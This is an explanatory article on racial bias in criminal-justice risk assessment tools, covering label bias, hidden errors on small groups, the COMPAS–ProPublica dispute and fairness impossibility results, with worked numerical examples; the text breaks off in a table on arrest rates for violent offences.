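# Racial bias in predictive algorithms: skewed training data and hidden errors on small groups

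## How risk scores are built and how they can go wrong by race

A predictive algorithm is racially biased if its predictions tend to be worse, or to do more harm, for people of some races than for others. These algorithms use records of earlier cases to estimate something not yet known about a person or a place. Lenders, employers and hospitals use them, but much of the evidence of bias comes from criminal justice, where police, courts and prisons keep large files on past outcomes and where someone can lose their liberty because of a wrong prediction.

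Risk scores can go wrong by race in two main ways. First, the records used to build them may be skewed because police or courts treated groups unequally or recorded something other than what people did, and the system then reproduces the distortion. Second, even when the records are sound, the model may fit the majority but make errors on a small minority group, while its overall accuracy still looks good.

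A risk assessment tool is a formula or model that scores a person's chance of a future event such as rearrest. Pretrial tools estimate whether someone released before trial will miss court or get arrested again. Sentencing tools, such as the commercial product COMPAS, estimate the chance that a convicted person will reoffend. Prison classification tools, such as PATTERN in the US federal prisons, sort prisoners by risk and can affect who leaves early. Place-based crime prediction uses past crime data to mark "hot spots" where police expect more crime. Face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns likely matches. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) covers all these uses and describes most AI then used in criminal justice as conventional statistics.

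### From records to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its formula is public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed this pretrial tool, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide.

Building a tool starts with choosing a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The PSA has three, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, which helps courts use the tool. "Failure to appear" means that a person missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. The third label is a new arrest for a violent offence. A judge worried about public safety wants to know whether the person will commit a crime, but no file records every crime, so the tool uses arrest as a substitute, known as a proxy label.

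The developers next chose the features, the pieces of information the model uses to make its prediction. They had hundreds of candidates and kept the nine that best predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions, according to a fact sheet on the tool (Stanford Law School, 2019). The nine include age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates, but not race.

Training then sets the weight of each feature. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, a guide from a criminal justice news site, likens the training data to a spreadsheet in which each row holds one past case, with its features and known outcome. A fitting procedure looks for the weights that bring the predictions closest to those outcomes. The PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. Even a dataset that large lacks these outcomes for people held in jail until trial, because they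 had no chance to miss a hearing or get arrested on release. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

The weights in a risk score can be fitted with simple methods. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole points. Most risk tools in use around the world seem to rest on similarly old techniques. The only exception in use that the reviewers could identify was a system at Pennsylvania's parole board, which combines many decision trees. Neither of the two faults requires an opaque or advanced model, so even a points table that a clerk could add up by hand can have both.

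After training a model, developers test it on cases they held back or on new ones, comparing its predictions with what the records show. The PSA's developers used more than 500,000 further cases, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*.

The PSA adds up a person's points and converts the totals for missed court dates and new arrests to scales from 1 to 6. For violent arrest, it either flags the person or doesn't. Each locality writes its own policy matching scores to conditions of release, which sets the thresholds, the scores at which a person's treatment changes. Judges still make the decision, and in the first randomised trial of such a tool in court, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time.

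### Measuring errors on 1,000 people

Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 released people into three bands, with predicted chances of a new arrest of 20%, 40% and 60%. Two years later the (invented) records look like this:

| Band | Predicted chance | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Medium | 40% | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| High | 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
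| All | | 1,000 | 360 | 640 |

The base rate, the share of the group with the recorded outcome, is 36%. If the court flags only the high band, three error measures follow:

- The false positive rate is the share flagged among people without a new arrest: 80 of 640, or 12.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share not flagged among people with a new arrest: 240 of 360, or about 67%.
- The positive predictive value is the share with a new arrest among people flagged: 120 of 200, or 60%.

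The false positive rate and the positive predictive value both involve the same 80 people but divide by different totals, and much of the argument about fairness is over which total matters.

Moving the threshold changes all three measures, even though the model stays the same. If the court flags the medium band as well, the false positive rate rises to 50% (320 of 640), the false negative rate falls to about 22% (80 of 360) and the positive predictive value drops to about 47% (280 of 600). Data cannot determine which kind of error to reduce. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, note that police may want few false negatives while the communities they patrol may want few false positives.

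Two other measures need no threshold. Calibration is how closely the predicted chance matches the observed frequency. The invented tool is exactly calibrated, since 20%, 40% and 60% of the people in the three bands had a new arrest, as predicted. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counted as half. Pairing each of the 360 people who had a new arrest with each of the 640 who did not gives 230,400 pairs. The person with the new arrest scores higher in 118,400 pairs and ties in 73,600. The AUC is therefore (118,400 + 36,800) / 230,400, or about 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Real tools do about as well. One systematic review of six pretrial instruments, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

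AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the tool had predicted 10%, 20% and 30% for the same three bands, its AUC would still be 0.67, but it would understate everyone's risk by half. Very few validation studies report calibration, so this kind of error can go unnoticed.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is an even weaker guide. The tool gets 680 of the 1,000 people right, while a rule that flagged nobody would get 640 right.

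### Skewed records

All of these measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Suppose that 1,000 released people live in a mostly Black neighbourhood and 1,000 in a mostly white one, and that 200 in each commit a new offence. Police patrol the Black neighbourhood more heavily and arrest half of the offenders there, but only a quarter in the white one. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the files show 100 new arrests in the Black neighbourhood and 50 in the white one. A model trained on those files, with any feature that tracks the neighbourhood, will predict a 10% chance of reoffending for the first group and 5% for the second.

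Testing the model on cases held back from the same files gives observed rates of 10% and 5%, so the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, even though people in the two neighbourhoods behaved identically. This is called label bias, a gap between the proxy label and the true outcome that differs systematically between groups.

The *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, distinguishes accuracy, which is how well a model's predictions match the held-back data, from validity, which is how well they match the real world. A model can have high accuracy and poor validity. This distinction also affects what "false positive" means, because some of the 80 people in the earlier table may have offended without getting caught, and some of the 360 with a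 new arrest may have done nothing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this point to dispute the common claim that fairer tools must be less accurate. If the data used to measure errors are biased, a tool with more measured errors is not necessarily worse at predicting crime.

Arrests are often used as features too, as part of a person's criminal history. If policing inflated one group's criminal histories but the labels were accurate, a test by race would show the model overpredicting risk for that group. When policing inflates both the histories and the labels, the inflated predictions can match the inflated labels, and the test can show no problem.

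Evaluators need evidence from outside police files to find label bias. Partnership on AI suggests surveys of crime victims, or surveys in which people report their own offences. Another option is to predict missed court dates, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that do so because this label depends less on policing. But the label groups people who flee with people who had a family emergency or no way to get to the courthouse, so even an accurate record of missed court dates can be misread as a measure of flight.

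How much this matters in practice depends on the tool's data. In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a survey of current uses for the research organisation RAND, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) concluded that tools relying on past arrests, charges and supervision violations tend to reproduce racial and socioeconomic disparities. Their work is a scan of existing literature, so it is better evidence that this tendency exists than of how large the effect is.

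### Hidden errors on small groups

In a second version of the example with 1,000 people, the records are right. Fifty of the people belong to a small minority, and ten of those fifty had a new arrest. For this group the tool works no better than a coin toss. It flags five of the ten who had a new arrest and twenty of the forty who did not.

| | Small group | Everyone else | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
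| People | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| False positive rate | 50% (20 of 40) | 10% (60 of 600) | 12.5% (80 of 640) |
| Positive predictive value | 20% (5 of 25) | 66% (115 of 175) | 60% (120 of 200) |

The right-hand column is the same as before. An aggregate metric, computed over everyone together, barely changes when the score fails for 5% of them. The high band is still calibrated at 60% overall, but members of the small group in that band had only a 20% chance of a new arrest. Statisticians call it differential prediction when people with the same score but from different groups have the outcome at different rates.

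Training tends to produce this result without anyone intending it, because the fitting procedure reduces total error and fifty people contribute little to the total. Suresh and Guttag point out that the problem can arise even when the sample mirrors the population, since a group that is 5% of the population will also be 5% of the data.

Unlike label bias, this fault is visible in existing records once someone computes the measures separately for each group. But the results are unreliable for small groups. With only forty people in the denominator, four more or fewer flags change the false positive rate by ten percentage points.

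One review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that predictive performance was generally comparable across racial and ethnic groups, though three of the studies reported worse performance for defendants of colour. The reviewers caution that this result rests on one notion of fairness, whether people with the same prediction have the outcome equally often, and that comparing false positive and false negative rates might have led to a different conclusion. APPR also describes the PSA as predicting well across all racial and ethnic groups. These findings are evidence against large hidden errors on the groups tested, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the records are skewed, because predictions of new arrests are checked against the arrest records themselves.

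### Why the remedy depends on the fault

Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it seldom rates women as suitable. Adding many more women's files doesn't improve his model, because the ratings in those files reflect the same kind of human opinion.

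One step selects which people enter the data, and another converts what they did into what the file records. Collecting more cases changes only the selection, because each new case is still recorded in the same way. With twice as many people from the two neighbourhoods above, the files would show 200 arrests in one and 100 in the other, and the model's estimates would still be 10% and 5%, with less statistical uncertainty.

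More data can fix errors on a small group, but it is not always enough. If a feature means something different in that group, a single formula may fit the group badly however many cases there are, and the model must be able to treat the feature differently for that group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups.

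A tool can have both skewed training data and hidden errors on a small group, and fixing the errors may entrench the skew. Suppose an agency finds that its tool predicts rearrest poorly for a small minority, and retrains it on ten times as many of that group's files. The measured errors fall, but if police arrest members of the group more readily for the same conduct, the new model reproduces that disparity more faithfully than the old one did.

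In a third situation, the records are complete and correct, but one group really does offend more often because of poverty or exclusion caused by earlier discrimination. Sandra Mayson, a law professor quoted in The Appeal, attributes racial differences in crime rates, where they exist, to these causes. People disagree about whether to call the resulting predictions biased. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) argue that perfectly measured crime data would be statistically unbiased but still normatively biased, since crime rates reflect social conditions and how the law defines crime. Suresh and Guttag call this situation "historical bias" and treat it as a concern about the state of the world.

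Better measurement would remove the false gap between the two neighbourhoods but leave a real one in place. Courts would still have to decide how to respond to a high score. Mitchell and colleagues note that the usual choice between release and detention leaves out other options, such as text-message reminders of court dates, money for transport and help with childcare.

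## The COMPAS dispute and what counts as bias

The best-known dispute over racial bias in a risk assessment tool concerns COMPAS, made by Northpointe, now called equivant. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that people with the same score had new arrests at similar rates whatever their race. The same figures support both statements, and much of the later research on fairness grew out of attempts to explain why.

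COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10 on several scales, including the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. Race is not an input, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out. The full questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most are used in a separate assessment of a person's needs and not in the risk score.

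### ProPublica's test

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS mainly to decide who goes free before trial, and is subject to Florida's strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then searched public criminal records up to 1 April 2016 for new cases, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% had errors.

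The label was whether a defendant was arrested again within two years, a period that ProPublica took from Northpointe's guide. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances or arrests for missing court. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated everyone who scored medium or high as flagged because, according to the company's guide, those scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. The two-year file held 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

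| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among people who did have a new arrest, it gave a low score to 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones. Both kinds of error disadvantaged Black defendants. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that made the findings public, opened with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with juvenile misdemeanours who had briefly taken a child's bicycle, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white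 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions who had shoplifted tools, scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

Two cases prove little, but the pattern in the table doesn't depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than with the original cutoff. For the separate violent crime score, the rates were 38% and 18%.

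ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, given the same age, sex, prior crimes and later arrest outcome. Although the regression controls for more factors than the raw error rates do, it still compares the scores of people who had the same outcome. Northpointe and its defenders wanted to compare the outcomes of people who had the same score.

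### The reply

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the newsroom relied on statistics that ignored the different base rates of the two groups. Northpointe asked what happened to the people whom COMPAS had flagged. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag was, if anything, slightly more often right for Black defendants. The company also pointed out that the AUC was similar for both groups.

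Researchers outside the company made the same case at greater length. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel took their criterion for bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which consider a test biased if it shows differential prediction. They applied this criterion to 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data.

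| COMPAS level | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. After accounting for score, age and sex, Flores and colleagues found that adding race did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. The rates for violent arrests were less similar, with 38% of high-scoring white defendants and 47% of high-scoring Black defendants having one, but they did not consider this difference significant either. The small gaps that do appear point toward COMPAS understating Black defendants' chance of arrest relative to white defendants'.

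They also argued that ProPublica had tested the wrong population, because Northpointe designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not defendants awaiting trial. That may be a fair defence of the product, but Broward County was giving these scores to pretrial defendants, so ProPublica tested the tool on people it was being used to score. They also objected to merging the medium and high risk levels. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, later computed the error rates at every possible threshold on the same data and found a racial imbalance across the range.

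### The identity that links the two findings

Chouldechova showed that, given the different base rates, the finding Northpointe cited makes a finding like ProPublica's unavoidable. The argument relies only on the definitions of the error measures.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, Np have a new arrest, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes Np × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people without a new arrest then gives the false positive rate, FPR:

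FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

N has cancelled out. Nothing in the derivation depends on how the tool works, or on whether a computer or a person did the flagging. With the Broward counts, the three factors are:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

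The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The first factor, which contains only the base rates, is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. The second lowers the ratio by 15%, because flags on Black defendants were right slightly more often. The third raises it by 38%, because among defendants who were later arrested again, COMPAS had flagged a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants. This breakdown doesn't identify causes, since a different threshold would change the second and third factors together.

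Suppose someone adjusted COMPAS so that both groups had the positive predictive value and false negative rate of the whole dataset, about 61% and 37%. The groups' rates of new arrest would still differ, so the false positive rate would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If both groups instead had the overall false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37%, then 67% of flagged Black defendants would have a new arrest, compared with 56% of flagged white defendants. A judge who noticed this would have a reason to take a flag more seriously when the defendant was Black.

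So if two groups have different base rates, a tool with equal positive predictive values for both must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates. The only exceptions are a tool whose flags are never wrong and one that never flags anyone who will be arrested.

Chouldechova also distinguishes equal positive predictive value from calibration, since the two are often confused. A score can be perfectly calibrated in both groups and still have a different positive predictive value in each, because "flagged" covers everyone who scores from 5 to 10. If a larger share of the flagged people in one group score 9 or 10, a larger share of them will be arrested again. In Broward, both conditions happened to roughly hold.

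### The impossibility theorem

The identity is about a yes-or-no flag, and one might hope to escape it by giving judges the score itself. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed off that route. They considered a tool that assigns each person a probability, and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
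- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Northpointe's defence rests on the first condition and ProPublica's complaint on the other two. Under the theorem, all three can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that everyone gets a correct score of 0 or 1.

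A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome, and x the average score of people without it. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group must equal the base rate p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y), which has the same base-rate factor as Chouldechova's identity. If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

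Equal base rates make the three conditions achievable but do not guarantee them. A tool could then meet all three by giving everybody the base rate as their score, but it could not tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. Neither was true of the Broward data, where the AUC was around 0.7 and the base rates were 51% and 39%.

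The theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's private estimates. Replacing COMPAS with human judgement would therefore leave the conflict in place, and might make it harder to measure. The theorem also doesn't settle which condition to relax, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one.

### Do unequal error rates show bias?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues roughly that if unequal error rates follow from arithmetic, they may not be evidence against a tool at all. The invented tool from the previous section illustrates this. In that example, 20%, 40% and 60% of people in the low, medium and high bands have a new arrest. Suppose those figures are right for everyone, and the court flags only the high band. Suppose also that three groups of 1,000 people differ only in how many fall in each band.

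| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low band | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Medium band | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| High band | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| Base rate | 36% | 44% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 28.6% | 6.3% |
| False negative rate | 66.7% | 45.5% | 83.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The court treats everyone with the same risk identically, yet the false positive rate in group B is more than twice that in group A. Group C has the same base rate as group A but half its false positive rate, because fewer of its members are in the high band. Error rates are averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on the spread of risk within the group as well as the court's rule. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In their view, discrimination shows at the margin, in whether one group faces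 a different threshold.

To equalize the error rates by lowering group B's false positive rate to 12.5%, the court would have to stop flagging 225 of the group's 400 high-band members while still flagging people in group A with the same 60% risk. Of those 225, 135 would be arrested again. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold, set by weighing the harm of detention against the harm of crime. If a crime does twice as much harm as detaining someone, the court should detain people with at least a 50% risk. They allow exceptions, for example if detention does more social damage to one group than to another.

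This argument is persuasive as a warning against treating any gap in error rates as proof of a badly built tool. It is weaker as a defence of a particular tool, because the spread of risk scores depends partly on which features the designer chooses. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a lender that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates whatever their race, the scores are calibrated, yet the lender turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-default neighbourhoods. A lender could use this method to discriminate deliberately and still pass Northpointe's test.

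The test can still reveal some faults, and it revealed one in COMPAS. Fewer than half of the women in Broward with a score of 7 were arrested again, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. The women's rate was about the same as that of men with a score of 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

The other response to Corbett-Davies and Goel is to accept their arithmetic and look at whom the errors harm. Chouldechova models a simple policy in which defendants flagged as high-risk receive the maximum penalty and those with low scores receive the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then the difference in false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. If a flag adds twelve months, the Broward rates imply that Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about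 two and a half months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. Base rates explain much of this gap, but the defendants would still serve the extra time. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that people in the higher-scoring group who never go on to offend have done nothing to deserve their higher scores.

How much this matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged as high risk. Chouldechova limits her argument to uses in which a high score brings a harsher penalty. Some agencies instead use scores to decide who gets extra support. In those cases, a person may benefit from being wrongly flagged, and the greater harm may come from a score that is wrongly low. Under such a policy, nearly half of the white defendants in Broward who were later arrested again would have missed out on help.

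Later writers have largely accepted this division. The 2025 review of discrimination law and AI describes the disagreement as mainly about the standard of fairness, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that both sides were right about what they measured. That seems correct but incomplete. A judge can see from similar outcomes at the same score that the score means roughly the same thing for both groups, and the public can see from error rates which group bears more of the mistakes. A court that uses the score to detain people needs to know both.

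### An error in the two-year file

ProPublica published its Broward data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. The data contained a mistake that nobody publicly pointed out for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates on which people had received their scores.

The records ended on 1 April 2016, so a two-year follow-up was possible only for people scored by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied that cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. Someone scored in September 2014 was therefore dropped from the file if they had no new arrest, but kept if they were arrested again in 2015. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the regression sample as containing only people with two years of data, "for an apples to apples comparison", but the file included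 998 people with new arrests who should have been excluded.

Barenstein removed them and recomputed the results:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

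The correction lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but does not change ProPublica's central finding. The false positive rate stays the same because it is computed only from people without a new arrest, and the correction removed none of them. The false negative rate barely moves because the 998 extra people it removed had much the same mix of low and higher scores as the rest of those with a new arrest.

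The faulty data affect Northpointe's side of the argument a little more. Both the company and Flores and colleagues used the file without noticing the problem, so the rearrest rates they reported are too high. In the corrected data, about half of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged had no new arrest, and the gap in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants widens from about four percentage points to six. Some of that gap would exist even with a perfectly calibrated score, because Black defendants' scores were higher within the flagged range. A flag still indicates a broadly similar chance of rearrest for both groups, but the rates are less close than the 2016 exchange suggested.

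### Groups the file can hardly test

Everything so far concerns Black and white defendants. The sheriff's office also recorded people as Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "Other", but these groups were small. ProPublica's regression included 6,172 people, of whom 3,175 were Black, 2,103 were white and 343 were "Other". Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants together made up the remaining 551.

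The regression estimates are much less precise for the smallest groups. After the same adjustments as before, Hispanic defendants had about 0.65 times the odds of white defendants of getting a medium or high score, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, which is narrow enough to be useful. For Asian defendants, the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.0, so their odds could be anywhere from about a third of white defendants' odds to double them. The estimate for Native American defendants is 4.0, with an interval from 0.9 to 18. The data can't show whether COMPAS treated Native Americans in Broward County far more harshly than anyone else or about the same as white defendants.

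Only the Hispanic group is large enough for a study of its own. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare COMPAS's accuracy and outcomes for Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants, out of concern that a tool developed mainly on white people may rely on risk factors that don't apply to other cultures. Neither ProPublica's finding nor Northpointe's reply has been confirmed or refuted for the Asian and Native American defendants.

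### *State v. Loomis*

While the two sides argued over Florida, a Wisconsin case tested whether judges could use COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge cited the score, among other reasons, in refusing probation. Loomis argued that this violated due process because Northpointe kept the formula secret, the score described groups rather than him, and it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016 in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but not as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. It also required reports containing a score to warn judges of its limits, including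 that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court cited ProPublica's analysis and noted that Northpointe disputed it, but said it was in no position to judge the science.

### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which totals to divide by when calculating error rates, but both counted a person as having reoffended if the files showed a new arrest. Flores and colleagues list this measure among the limitations of their study, and Barenstein notes that the amount and aggressiveness of policing may affect the result, but neither could correct for it.

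The assumption matters as much for Northpointe's finding as for ProPublica's. Some of ProPublica's false positives may be people who offended without getting caught. If policing is unequal, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods, COMPAS could overstate Black defendants' risk and still pass Northpointe's test for differential prediction. The base rates of 51% and 39% would also partly reflect policing, and so would the part of the error gap that the identity attributes to them.

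Chouldechova's identity and the impossibility theorem hold for any label, so neither can be used to detect a faulty one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reanalysed the COMPAS data in 2026 and found racial bias in the dataset itself. But the Broward file does not record offences that never led to an arrest, so nobody can use it alone to work out how far each group's arrest rate differs from its rate of offending.

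## Arrest records used in place of crimes

In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, residents offended equally often, but police caught a larger share of the offenders in one of them. Let d be the chance that an offence leads to an arrest. If a share r of a group commits one offence each, and police arrest nobody by mistake, the share of the group with an arrest is d × r. A model trained on arrests learns d × r, because that is the only rate in its data. Label bias by race arises when d differs between racial groups.

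Take two groups of 1,000 people with different values of d:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who offend (r) | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of arrest given an offence (d) | 50% | 30% |
| People with an arrest | 150 | 90 |
| Model's prediction | 15% | 9% |
| Arrest rate in held-back records | 15% | 9% |

As with the neighbourhoods, the model passes a calibration test, but the same score corresponds to a different chance of offending in each group. Dividing a score by d gives that chance, so a person with a score of 15% has a 30% chance in group A and a 50% chance in group B. A court that detains everyone above a fixed score therefore holds group A to a harsher standard.

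A model that treated the groups alike would do worse on the test. With no feature that tracks group membership, it would predict the pooled arrest rate of 12% for everyone. The arrest rates in the held-back records would still be 15% for group A and 9% for the other group. An evaluator checking for differential prediction would therefore conclude that the score understates group A's risk, even though the two groups offend equally.

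Comparisons by race depend on the ratio between the two groups' values of d. If police caught 40% of offenders in both groups, the model would understate everyone's risk by the same proportion and could still rank people correctly. Repeat offending reduces the distortion. Someone who offends three times, with the same independent chance of arrest each time, has an 88% chance of at least one arrest in group A and a 66% chance in group B, a ratio of 1.3 instead of the 1.7 for a single offense. Wrongful arrests can increase the distortion if they fall mostly on the group that police watch more closely.

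Almost any label has some error of this kind. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on data bias and the EU's AI Act, calls measurement bias inevitable and most troubling when it skews the label against a vulnerable group. Whether arrest records are skewed this way depends on the type of crime.

### Drug and traffic offences

For a burglary or an assault, d depends largely on whether someone calls the police and whether officers then find the offender. Drug possession and most traffic offences have no victim to report them. Police have to discover them, so d depends on where officers patrol and whom they stop.

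The racial gap in how often a crime leads to arrest appears to be large for drugs. According to survey and arrest figures that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. That is nearly three times as many arrests per user as for everyone else. The comparison is rough because it counts users rather than occasions of use, and drug arrests include arrests for selling. For marijuana possession alone, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report similar rates of use across racial groups but about twice the arrest rate for Black people.

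There is less evidence on traffic offences. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) cites a federal investigation of the police in Ferguson, Missouri, which found that legitimate public safety efforts did not explain the city's large racial disparities in stops, citations and arrests. This is strong evidence about one department, but it gives no value for d. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) provides a national estimate for drink-driving. It used a survey that asks people about their own offences and arrests, and found that among men who drove under the influence, Black and Hispanic men were more likely to be arrested than white men.

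National arrest totals alone would not have shown this. Mayson calculates that in 2017 the arrest rate per Black resident was at least twice the rate per white resident in every FBI crime category except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. But arrests per resident depend on the rate of offending multiplied by the chance that an offence leads to arrest. If fewer Black residents drive drunk, a modest gap in drink-driving arrests can hide a larger gap in the chance of being arrested for it.

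### Violent crime

Many researchers accept that drug arrests are skewed but defend arrests for violence as the least biased measure available. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, identify three grounds for this view. The racial mix of attackers described by victims in surveys roughly matches that of people arrested. Earlier studies of crimes known to police found that Black offenders were, if anything, less likely than white ones to be arrested. And officers have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

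To test the defence, Fogliato and colleagues used incident reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The reports describe the offender whether or not police arrested anyone, so the researchers could calculate the share of incidents that led to an arrest for each race. They kept cases with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, which left about 3.5 million incidents.

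| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
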